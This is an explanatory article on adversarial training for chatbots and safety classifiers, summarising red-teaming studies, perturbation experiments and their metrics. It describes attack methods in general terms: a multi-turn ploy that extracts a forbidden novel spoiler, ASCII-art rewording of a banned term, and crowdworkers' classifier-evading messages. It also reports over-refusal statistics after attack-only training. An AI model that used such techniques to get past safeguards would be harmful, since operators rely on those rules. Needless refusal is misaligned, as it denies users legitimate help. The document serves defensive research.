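# Adversarial Data for Training Robust Dialogue Models

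## What makes a dialogue model robust, and how does an attack become training data?

A dialogue model, such as a chatbot or AI assistant, is a program that produces the next reply in a conversation from the conversation so far. Some users try to make these models fail, for instance by getting an assistant to insult someone or explain something its operator wants withheld. Such an attempt is called an attack. A person may write it or another program may compute it, and it may take one message or many. Developers can keep the attacks that worked, decide what the model should have replied, and train the model on the resulting examples, which are called adversarial data. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks, which developers either collect beforehand or generate during training. Developers hope this makes the model robust, so that it keeps replying properly when a user's messages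 are odd or hostile.

### How a model comes to reply as it does

Present-day dialogue models are language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a template joins all the messages in a conversation into one sequence and marks each with a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The operator's rules and a user's attempt to get around them are therefore parts of the same sequence, and the model gives the rules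 more weight largely because of its training.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a conversation and a reply to imitate. It adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply's tokens more probable, and excludes the user's tokens from the calculation so the model does not learn to write the user's side. When the conversation is an attack, the model is trained to imitate the target reply, which is the reply the developers want it to give to that attack.

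Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, in which a person or another model has judged one reply better. In the common version, a separate reward model learns to score each reply. It estimates the probability that the better reply is preferred as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and worse replies and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. A successful attack readily supplies such a pair, with the model's failed reply as the worse one and a reply that would have resisted the attack as the better one.

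In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of imitating fixed ones. A reward model or some other check scores the replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Attacks are the conversations that the model has to answer.

Many operators also run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels each message or reply as safe or unsafe so that other software can block the unsafe ones. Adversarial data can train the classifier too, and each example needs only a label. Some classifiers read one message at a time, but an unsafe request may take several turns to emerge, so *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains classifiers on compressed versions of whole conversations.

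### Two kinds of robustness

In one sense, a dialogue model is robust if it understands users whose wording varies. A customer who asks a bank's assistant to freeze a card should get the same help if she misspells "freeze" or says "block" instead. Users can produce such variations without hostile intent, but an attacker can also exploit a model that handles them badly. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that inserted typing errors can fool dialogue systems.

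People also call a model robust if it keeps to its rules of conduct while a user tries to make it break them. Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016, was an early public failure. Users attacked it, it posted offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the apology that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published that week.

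The two kinds of robustness overlap in places. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an attack in which a chatbot refuses a request containing a forbidden term in plain English, then complies when the user draws the term as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot should have handled both requests alike because they mean the same thing, but its rule didn't carry over to an unfamiliar form. Progress on one kind of robustness need not bring the other, though. A model that is good at understanding misspelt requests will also understand misspelt harmful ones, and a model that has learned to distrust strange phrasing may refuse to help a confused customer.

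### The objective behind adversarial training

The standard mathematical statement comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label, such as "cat". D is the source of these pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over them. θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. δ is a change the attacker makes to x, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

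The inner maximum in the formula represents the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which chooses the parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. In practice, the training program changes a photograph's pixels in small steps that raise the loss, moving the result back into S whenever a step takes it outside. It then trains on the altered photograph with the original label. The best models that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under their strongest attacks, but only 46% of small colour photographs.

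The formula is appealing because a small loss for every change in S guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds. The guarantee does not cover changes outside S. NIST also notes that training this way usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and requires a lot of computation, because new attacks must be generated throughout.

### Why the formula does not carry over to conversation

The formula works only if y stays correct after the change. That is a reasonable assumption for photographs, because a cat with slightly shifted pixels is still a cat. But a word can't be shifted slightly, only replaced by another, and Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) point out in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* that even a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning a great deal. Suppose someone asks a pet shop's assistant whether a dog may eat carrots. If "carrots" is replaced with "grapes",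 the right reply changes from yes to no. Keeping the old reply in training, as the image recipe does, would teach the model to give dangerous advice. A person or a program therefore has to decide the correct reply again for an altered message.

The picture made of keyboard characters is the opposite case, because nearly everything on the screen changes but the right reply stays the same. Distance between strings of characters is therefore a poor measure of distance in meaning, which makes it hard to say what S should contain. Work on dialogue mostly keeps the contest between attacker and defender without the guarantee, and people or other models carry out the search in the inner maximum. In *GPT-Red* (2026), where the attacks keep changing during training, an attacker model earns a higher score the closer it brings the defender to a maximally harmful answer, and the defender is trained to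 lower that score. Two filters roughly serve as S. One rejects attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations, and the other rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for something superficial, such as a translation.

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) uses "adversarial" in a different sense, taken from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method from image generation in which two models train against each other. One model generates replies. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a human wrote the dialogue, and this probability becomes the first model's reward. The purpose was to fix the dull, generic and repetitive replies that dialogue models produced at the time. The reward depends only on how human a reply sounds, so a human-sounding insult could score highly, and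 no part of the training involves trying to make the model break a rule.

### One conversation through five steps

Dinan and colleagues borrowed their procedure from a contest for writing secure programs. They built a system, had people try to break it, fixed it by training on what those people found, and repeated the process. Most later work follows some version of this loop.

A bookshop runs an assistant with one special rule, never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel. A customer asks outright who did it, and the assistant declines. She says she is writing a quiz for her reading group, and it helps her with a few easy questions. Then she asks it to check her answer sheet, where she has written that the gardener did it, and the assistant tells her it was the doctor.

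Someone has to find a failure before it can become training data, and a single trial is often too few because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 attacks from a public collection called WildJailbreak and drew 64 replies to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model never failed on 2,607 of the attacks and always failed on 5. The researchers kept the 2,388 that worked some of the time, since each supplied both a failure to correct and a safe reply to copy. Among the half of these that worked least often, 39% had worked exactly once in 64 tries.

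Labeling an attack requires reading the whole exchange, because "It was the doctor" is innocent in most conversations and the request to check an answer sheet looks innocent too. Two reviewers might still disagree if one assumes that a customer who writes a quiz about a novel has finished it. At scale, the reviewer is usually a judge model, which labels whether an attack succeeded or whether a reply was a refusal. Gupta and colleagues used the majority verdict of three safety classifiers to reduce the effect of any one classifier's quirks.

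**Developers choose the target reply.** The assistant could refuse to look at the quiz, or it could skip that one question and check the others, which follows the rule and still helps the customer. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws its target replies from 20 fixed wordings of a refusal, while Gupta and colleagues picked one of the model's own safe replies at random. *TRACE* (2026) gets several examples from a long conversation by cutting it at every user message. The bookshop exchange would give three, including one that ends when the customer has asked only for help with easy questions.

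**Developers mix the attack with ordinary data.** A model trained only on this example and others like it might learn to treat all quizzes as harmful. So developers add everyday conversations about opening hours and recommendations, along with look-alikes, which are harmless requests in the style or vocabulary of a harmful one. Here, a look-alike could be a customer's quiz about where famous authors were born. Gupta and colleagues used one look-alike per attack, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* used two harmless requests per harmful one, and Dinan and colleagues, who were training a classifier, used nine safe messages per offensive one. The 9:1 ratio matched the Wikipedia comments that Dinan and colleagues had started from, and the 2:1 ratio kept an experiment's comparisons fair, so neither is evidence about the best mixture.

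**Retest.** Replaying the quiz conversation shows only whether the model has learned about that quiz. A useful retest also includes other kinds of attack, such as a customer who claims to be the novel's translator. *CHASE* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for typically training and testing on the same family of attacks. This criticism favors the paper's own wider test, but the problem is real. The retest also needs harmless requests that look harmful, to check for needless refusals. *Robust Critics* (2026) describes these as the reverse of attacks, which are harmful but look harmless. Any conversation the model fails goes back to the start of the loop.

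### Putting numbers on the result

Suppose a safety classifier checks 100 messages, 10 of which are offensive. It flags 12, and 8 of those are offensive. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, 8 out of 12 or 67%. Recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flagged, 8 out of 10 or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 73% here. Accuracy is 94%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still score 90%, which is why Dinan and colleagues preferred F1 on the offensive class alone. On Wikipedia comments, their first classifier scored 83.4% by that measure and 96.7% when they averaged F1 over both classes, weighted by class size.

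A dialogue model's attack success rate is the share of attacks that draw the forbidden reply, so defenders want it to be low. The rate depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose an attacker tries each of 20 forbidden goals five times, and 10 of the 100 tries succeed, spread over 8 goals. The rate is 10% per try but 40% per goal.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses 11 of 50 such requests has an over-refusal rate of 22%. The rate again depends heavily on which requests are chosen, since harmless requests that resemble harmful ones draw far more refusals than plain questions do. Engagingness is how much people want to keep talking to a model. Researchers usually measure it by showing judges two conversations and asking which partner they would rather continue with. If 45 of 100 judges choose the retrained model and 55 the old one, that is only weak evidence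 that retraining made the model less engaging, because 100 coin flips would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

The retest by Gupta and colleagues shows why a single number will not do. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when they trained on the hardest half of the usable attacks:

| Training | Attack success rate | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless requests |
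|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Attacks and look-alikes, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The model in the middle row has the lowest attack success rate, but it also refuses almost a third of plain requests. To check whether any further training would have had this effect, the researchers trained another copy on the same number of ordinary prompts. Its refusals of look-alikes rose by only 10 points, so the attacks themselves caused most of the increase. Mixing in look-alikes reversed a good part of the increase but raised attack success by 3 points, and the model still refused more than twice as many look-alikes as it had before any of this training.

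## How do altered user messages teach a model to follow meaning?

The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on attacks alone refused most harmless messages that resembled attacks, which suggests it had learned to react more to wording than to what a user wanted. Researchers had found similar mistakes years earlier in models with no refusal training. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, edited ordinary messages, checked whether the reply changed when it should have, and then used the edited messages as training data.

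### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A model is over-sensitive if its reply changes when a small edit leaves the message's meaning the same. For example, a user who types "how I do install this" should get the same help as one who types "how do I install this". A model is over-stable if it gives the same reply even after an edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "install" with "uninstall".

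Niu and Bansal tested for over-sensitivity with five edits meant to preserve meaning. They swapped neighbouring words, dropped very common words such as "the", and replaced words and phrases with equivalents from a paraphrase dictionary. They also used a neural network to paraphrase whole sentences, and inserted grammar errors by working backwards from corrections that editors had made to journal articles. To test for over-stability, they negated a verb in each message or replaced a word with its antonym.

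Most of the tests used the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million conversations from chat logs in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The main model, VHRED, was a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. To score a reply, a program listed its technical verbs (activities, such as "install") and technical nouns (entities, such as "root"), then used F1 to compare each list with the one from the human reply in the log. VHRED scored 5.94 for activities and 3.52 for entities, out of 100. Both scores are very low, no doubt partly because a technical question can have many good answers and the log contains only one.

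### Why the two failures need different training

If an edit preserves a message's meaning, the person's original reply is still correct. Niu and Bansal could therefore pair the edited message with that reply and continue training as usual, by making the reply more probable.

Negation breaks this arrangement. The old reply is now wrong, and the corpus contains no right one because nobody ever answered the negated question. The researchers knew only that the old reply should be less probable after the edited message than after the original. They expressed this with a max-margin term, which penalises the model until the two probabilities are far enough apart:

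$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i\mid s_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; M + \log P(t_i\mid a_i) - \log P(t_i\mid s_i)\bigr)$$

Here s is the original message, a is the edited one and t is the reply. The first sum is the ordinary likelihood term. The paper prints it without the minus sign, which must be a mistake, because training lowers L and would then make correct replies less probable. The weight α was 1 and the margin M was 0.1.

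Suppose the original message is "I want to install the driver" and the reply is "download it from the website". The model gives this reply a log-probability of −12.00 after the original message and −12.04 after "I don't want to install the driver". The gap is 0.04, so the max-margin term is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. Training pushes the two values apart until the gap reaches 0.1, for example at −12.00 and −12.10, after which the term is zero and has no further effect. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the reply only has to be 10.5% more probable after the original message than after its negation. The term also gives the model no example of a good reply to the negated message.

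Niu and Bansal explain in an appendix that, in practice, they replaced t in the max-margin term with the model's own reply, produced by choosing the most probable word at each step. They started from a model that had finished ordinary training and so already favoured the person's reply after the original message, which means keeping t would have had little effect. The model's own replies changed as training went on, which kept supplying new cases.

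### What the training did

The table gives VHRED's scores as activity F1 / entity F1. On normal messages, before any of this training, it scored 5.94 / 3.52.

| Edit | Normal messages, after training on the edit | Edited messages, before training | Edited messages, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 6.42 / 3.74 | 6.10 / 3.42 | 6.47 / 3.64 |
| Dropped common words | 6.29 / 3.71 | 5.49 / 3.44 | 6.23 / 3.82 |
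| Dictionary paraphrase | 6.32 / 3.87 | 5.38 / 3.18 | 6.39 / 3.83 |
| Generated paraphrase | 6.11 / 3.66 | 4.25 / 2.48 | 5.89 / 3.60 |
| Grammar errors | 6.05 / 3.69 | 5.60 / 3.09 | 5.93 / 3.67 |
| Negation | 6.07 / 3.46 | 6.06 / 3.42 | 5.01 / 3.12 |
| Antonym | 5.98 / 3.56 | 5.85 / 3.56 | 5.43 / 3.43 |

Generated paraphrases lowered the scores most, and training on them brought the scores almost back to normal. Some of the drop, though, probably came from flawed paraphrases rather than over-sensitivity. Human raters gave the generated paraphrases 3.26 out of 5 for quality, and one published paraphrase of an instruction to download and compile a particular wireless package left out the package's name, so no model could have answered it properly.

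When an edit negates a message or substitutes an antonym, a high score is bad, because the score still measures similarity to the reply the original message received. VHRED's scores barely changed when the researchers negated its input, so it was giving much the same replies to messages with the opposite meaning. Max-margin training lowered the scores to 5.01 / 3.12.

Surprisingly, training on any of the five meaning-preserving edits improved scores on normal messages, and training on all five together raised them to 6.74 / 3.97. Human judges compared 100 replies from this last model with replies from the original. They preferred the retrained model 49% of the time and the original 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. However, they preferred the original, 41% to 37%, over a model retrained on dictionary paraphrases alone. The judges were not Ubuntu experts, so they could judge whether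 a reply sounded sensible but often not whether it would fix the computer.

### A model that read only the names

Niu and Bansal also tested DynoNet, a model for a cooperative puzzle. Two copies each hold a private list of entries, with details such as schools and companies, and must find the one entry on both lists. On each turn, a copy can write a message or guess an entry. Both copies see every guess, and the only penalty for a wrong guess is a lost turn.

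With normal messages, the pair solved 94% of puzzles. When the researchers replaced every word with a random one, the pair still solved 82%, because the guesses alone conveyed a lot of information. When they randomised everything except the names of the entities, the pair solved 95%. DynoNet had evidently learned to ignore everything in the messages except those names. This was an extreme case of over-stability that the usual measure of success had not detected.

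The max-margin term did not help with messages made of random words, because any particular reply to such a message is already very improbable, so the term is zero from the start. Inserting misleading names lowered success to 77%, but a model trained to ignore those names would also have learned to ignore the names it needed to solve the puzzle.

### Why normal performance improved, and whether that generalises

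In image recognition, adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Niu and Bansal found the opposite, most likely because they chose their edits without looking at the model's outputs, rather than searching for the edits that would hurt it most. The min-max objective trains on worst-case inputs, which need not resemble anything in the natural data, as Xu and colleagues point out. The swapped words, missing articles and bad grammar in Niu and Bansal's edits are common in real chat logs, so the edited conversations were close to being additional ordinary data. They paired the same reply with several wordings, which made the model less likely to depend on any one word.

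Max-margin training on negated messages also raised the normal scores of a second Ubuntu model, from 5.67 / 3.73 to 6.10 / 3.93. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same loss but replaced the negated messages with random ones. Neither Ubuntu model changed significantly, so the gain came from the negation edits. The researchers describe no equivalent control for the meaning-preserving edits, such as the same number of extra passes over unedited conversations, so longer training could explain some of the improvement that followed those edits.

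A stronger model probably wouldn't get the same benefit. VHRED was trained only on the conversations in this one corpus, and some of its replies amounted to "ok". Its vocabulary also treated "cake" and "cakes" as unrelated words, which caused one of its weaknesses. When Niu and Bansal rebuilt the model to read pieces of words, as current models do, grammar errors barely lowered its scores (5.86 / 3.54, against 5.99 / 3.66 on normal messages), even without adversarial training.

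*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) provides a more direct check. Task-oriented systems do jobs such as booking trains, and their language-understanding component turns each message into a short record, such as "train, destination = Cambridge". The researchers' toolkit, LAUG, edits messages in four ways. It alters words, paraphrases sentences, converts text to speech and back, which introduces recognition errors ("Leicester" becomes "lester"), and adds the hesitations and corrections of spoken language. Some edits change the meaning. For these, LAUG can replace "Cambridge" with "Liverpool" in both the message and the record, which gives a correct new label for ordinary training, so no max-margin term is needed.

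Liu and colleagues compared models pretrained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT, with models that were not, such as MILU. On a small dataset of about 1,100 training conversations, augmented training raised MILU's F1 on normal messages from 74.2 to 75.8, while BERT's fell from 78.8 to 78.2. On a dataset nearly eight times larger, neither changed by more than a tenth of a point. Augmented training thus seems to improve performance on normal messages mainly for weak models with little data.

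The gain in robustness did carry over to the larger dataset, where BERT's F1 rose from 82.4 to 89.9 on messages with speech-recognition errors and from 86.0 to 92.7 on those with hesitations and corrections. But these gains were narrow. When the researchers left speech-recognition errors out of the training data and kept the other three kinds of edit, BERT scored only 83.5 on those errors.

They also recorded 240 utterances from real speakers. BERT's score on the transcripts rose from 65.2 to 69.1 after augmented training. The improvement was about as large as the one on the artificial edits, but the scores were more than 20 points lower, partly because real speech often combines several problems in one sentence.

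### Changing what the user wants

Rewording a message tests only part of a model's understanding. In *CoCo*, Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) studied dialogue state trackers, which keep a running record of everything a user has asked for. Their program dropped, added or changed a requirement in the record for one turn of a conversation, for instance by adding a table for eight to a request for Chinese food. A language model then wrote a user message to match, and filters rejected messages that left out a requirement or introduced an extra one. Because the edited record served as the label, nobody had to work out how an edit had changed the message's meaning. Human checkers found that at least 96% of the messages in the altered conversations matched their labels.

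Paraphrases lowered the trackers' accuracy, the share of turns on which the whole record is correct, by at most 2 points. But unfamiliar names and unusual combinations of requirements cut one tracker's accuracy from 49.4% to 18.6%. The standard test had hidden this weakness, since more than 95% of its hotel, restaurant and station names also appeared in the training data.

Li and colleagues then added altered conversations to the training data of TripPy, the strongest of the three trackers. Its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on the hardest altered conversations and from 61.3% to 62.6% on the original test. Perhaps the original score rose because the added conversations contained requests the tracker had never seen, rather than paraphrases of old ones. The researchers used different names in the training and test sets, but the same program generated both, so part of the large gain came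 from the tracker learning that program's style.

### Impatient, vague and half-heard users

Recent work has moved from editing single messages to simulating users. The models in these studies are tool agents, assistants that look up and change records by calling other software. Another language model plays the customer, who is usually polite, clear and patient.

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers who ask for services that do not exist, wander off the subject, lose their temper or send half-finished messages. Every customer eventually supplies all the necessary information, so a failure means the agent mishandled the conversation. Digressions did the most harm on average. On booking tasks, they cut Qwen3-30b-a3b's success rate from 48.3% to 27.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%. All five models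 tested apologised far more often when customers were angry, which used up their limited steps and could make the customers angrier.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3b-instruct, on conversations with cooperative customers. It succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative test customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Training on an equal mixture of the four difficult behaviours raised success with customers asking for unavailable services to 85.7%, and the average over all five kinds of customer rose from 78.8% to 86.9%. Success with cooperative customers also rose to 93.5%, a difference of only about seven conversations in 356. The test customers came from the same simulator as the training customers, so the results don't show how the model would do with real people who are angry.

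In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The simulated users could be ambiguous, change their minds or ramble, and the software tools could fail or return false information. The agent attempted each task 64 times, with such noise in at most half of the attempts. Training increased the noise only after the agent did nearly as well on noisy attempts as on clean ones.

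These are the success rates of Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Noise in some attempts | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% |

Training on the right mixture of noisy and clean attempts improved results on both noisy and clean tests, but adding noise to every attempt was worse than adding none. Across six task areas and two model sizes, the method beat the same reinforcement learning without noise by 0.5 to 3 points on clean tests. The gains on noisy tests were larger, but they are less impressive because several of the same researchers had built the noisy benchmark around the same two sources of noise. The headline results also combine difficult users with faulty tools, so it is unclear how much the altered messages contributed.

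*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. The simulated user was cooperative, but some sentences of each reply were replaced with "[inaudible]" before the agent saw them. The user did not know that anything was missing. On retail tasks, Qwen3.5-4B trained with unmasked users succeeded 53.9% of the time with unmasked users and 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being masked. Training with users masked at the same rate lowered these figures to 47.1% and 39.2%. On booking tasks, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same success rate with masked users, at 74.6% and 74.8%. Mixing masked and unmasked users or raising the masking rate gradually produced no gain larger than the variation between repeated runs.

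Bao and colleagues added an instruction that made the agent ask questions five times as often after a muffled reply, but success changed by less than 2 points. The agent was poor at recognising which missing details the task still required. This resembles over-stability, since a lost detail should change what the agent does next.

Several differences could explain why the noise helped in Chen and colleagues' study but not in Bao and colleagues'. Missing sentences remove information that the agent needs, while a rambling user still provides it. Chen and colleagues also used larger models and, when scoring attempts, compared noisy ones only with other noisy ones. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

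Bao and colleagues did find one change that helped, a training method called STAGPO. The standard method they used gives every turn of a conversation the same credit for the final result, so a well-chosen question counts as much as a pointless repeated search. With STAGPO, the agent keeps a hidden note of what the task needs and what is still missing, and training compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. For the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, trained and tested with muffled users on booking tasks, success rose from 72.0% to 76.8%.

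Most of the benefit did not depend on muffled training users, however. After STAGPO training with only clear users, the 4B model succeeded with 80.8% of muffled users, compared with 74.6% for the standard method. Training with muffled users instead raised its success rate to 81.5%. The same change helped the 2B model more, raising its rate from 72.9% to 76.8%.

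## How do people attacking a chatbot produce training data?

Niu and Bansal chose their edits without looking at how the model responded to them. A person attacking a chatbot, by contrast, sends a message, reads the reply and changes her approach. Her messages therefore concentrate on whatever the system currently gets wrong, which makes them valuable as training data but unlike most of the messages the system will receive.

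### Writing offensive messages that a classifier misses

Dinan and colleagues first used their build, break and fix procedure on a safety classifier they had trained on Wikipedia comments. They asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers told them to count a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance.

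Workers could earn five points per session, with two tries for each point. The points had no cash value. After each message, workers saw how the classifier had labeled it, so they learned something about its weaknesses from a failed try. Half the time, the interface suggested a topic, such as commuting or Gouda cheese, to make the messages more varied.

Each round ended with 1,000 messages that had fooled the classifier. The researchers then retrained it on these messages, those from all earlier rounds and the Wikipedia comments. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the newest one. Workers' average scores fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the third round, 65% of the messages they tried fooled the original classifier but not the retrained one.

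For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to evade a classifier. About 18% of these contained an obscenity, compared with 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. Attackers used "not" more often and relied more on figures of speech and knowledge of the world. One message mentioned snakes hiding in the grass and contained no offensive word.

The researchers then trained one classifier on the ordinary offensive messages and another on the same number of attacks. These are their F1 scores for the offensive class on messages held back from training:

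| Tested on | Original classifier | Plus ordinary messages | Plus attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Attacks, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The zeros are by design, because a message counted only if it fooled the original classifier. Classifiers trained on attacks were clearly better at catching other attacks than those trained on ordinary insults, and the advantage grew as the attacks became subtler. But even after training on 800 attacks from the third round, the final classifier missed half of that round's held-out attacks.

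### The cost in false alarms

The last row of the table makes a large change hard to see. On Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4% over the three rounds, while recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. If the classifier reads 100 offensive comments and 900 safe ones, the original version catches about 82 of the offensive comments and raises about 14 false alarms. The final version catches about 86 and raises about 35, so it stops four or five more offensive comments but raises roughly 20 more false alarms.

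Adding the ordinary messages instead of the attacks raised the false alarms only to about 18, so most of the increase came from the attacks or from the way the researchers combined them with safe messages. Workers wrote only offensive messages. The new safe ones came from friendly conversations between strangers about their hobbies, so few of them would have resembled the attacks. The classifier may have learned to treat subtle or negative phrasing as a sign of offence. Dinan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but adding harmless messages that resembled the attacks would have been an obvious remedy.

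### Offence that depends on the conversation

In a fourth collection, workers saw part of a conversation between two people and had to continue it with an offensive reply. The classifier from the third round still received only the new message. Average scores went back up to 2.89, because workers could now insult someone with words that were harmless by themselves. In one example, a speaker says she loves to read, and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The messages were also shorter than in the earlier rounds, since the conversation supplied part of the meaning.

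Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 of these replies and trained new classifiers on 2,400 of them, mixed with safe replies and the earlier data. The best classifier scored an F1 of 66.4 with the preceding conversation as input and 59.0 without it. A much simpler model, which averages the meanings of the words in its input, did worse with the conversation (23.6) than without it (37.1), presumably because the extra words reduced the reply's share of the average.

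### Provoking the bot itself

In all of these collections, people wrote the offensive messages. A chatbot's developers also need examples of how their own system replies when users try to provoke it. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes an effort to collect them. Crowdworkers held 14-message conversations with a bot and tried to make it reply offensively. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would find it unsafe. Three other annotators later checked the labels.

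The result was Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, or BAD, a collection of 5,784 dialogues with about 79,000 messages. Annotators judged about 40% of the messages offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those messages. The bot gave at least one offensive reply in nearly four out of five dialogues.

Many workers began by swearing at the bot. This often worked, since the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of inoffensive ones. But existing classifiers could recognise swearing, so these conversations were of little use for training them. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions to suggest that workers ask open questions about sensitive subjects. In a logistic regression that controlled for the choice of bot and the worker's experience, the new instructions reduced the odds that a worker's message was offensive by about 30% and doubled the odds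 that the worker marked a bot's reply as unsafe.

However, the odds that the later annotators judged a reply unsafe rose by only about 20%. The new instructions may have changed what workers counted as a success more than what the bots wrote. This is a good reason to have someone other than the attacker check the labels.

Workers also became more successful as a conversation went on. According to the later annotators' labels, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message, roughly quadrupling over ten messages. Xu and colleagues believe that workers were discovering the particular bot's weaknesses. The conversations may instead have become more hostile, since these bots frequently copied the messages they had just received. Workers who went on to complete many tasks had already been more successful in their first, so letting people repeat the task kept the best attackers.

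A classifier trained on BAD and the earlier collections scored an F1 of 80.8 on BAD's test conversations, while the best classifier not trained on BAD scored 61.5. This comparison favors the new classifier because some of its training data came from the same collection as the test data, with the same task and many of the same bots. Little of the gain came from including earlier messages in the conversation, since a version trained on BAD but given only the latest message scored 78.3.

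Performance on Wikipedia comments fell only slightly this time, from 84.8 for a classifier of the same size trained without BAD to 83.3 for the one trained with it. Unlike the data from Dinan and colleagues' rounds, BAD contains about 42,000 safe training messages from the same hostile conversations as the offensive ones. These gave the classifier many examples of people or bots discussing sensitive subjects without causing offence. The researchers then used the classifier to filter a chatbot's replies.

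### Who does the attacking?

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger collection from the AI company Anthropic. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave every attack two chances to succeed and produced a pair of ranked replies, the form of data that preference training needs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs.

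The crowdworkers' pay came to at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and the researchers estimate that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, so the collection reflects the habits of a small group. Of the 115 people who answered a survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether people from different backgrounds attacked the models differently.

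Payment also affected the data. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a single template that asked for an insult, changing only the target and the first letter. A developer who counts each of these attacks separately will overestimate how varied the data is.

The workers also missed whole types of attack. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. The researchers themselves got a model to behave badly by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the data they released contained no attacks of this type. Some workers did ask about weapons or drugs, but the researchers doubted that those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one and suggested bringing in specialists.

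More recent projects draw on a wider range of people. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose attackers included members of the public, licensed professionals and security specialists. Software did the attacking in 190 of the 228. Much of the published work therefore no longer relies on people to write each attack, but the proportion is not a fair estimate of current practice, because "automated red-teaming" was one of the review's two search phrases.

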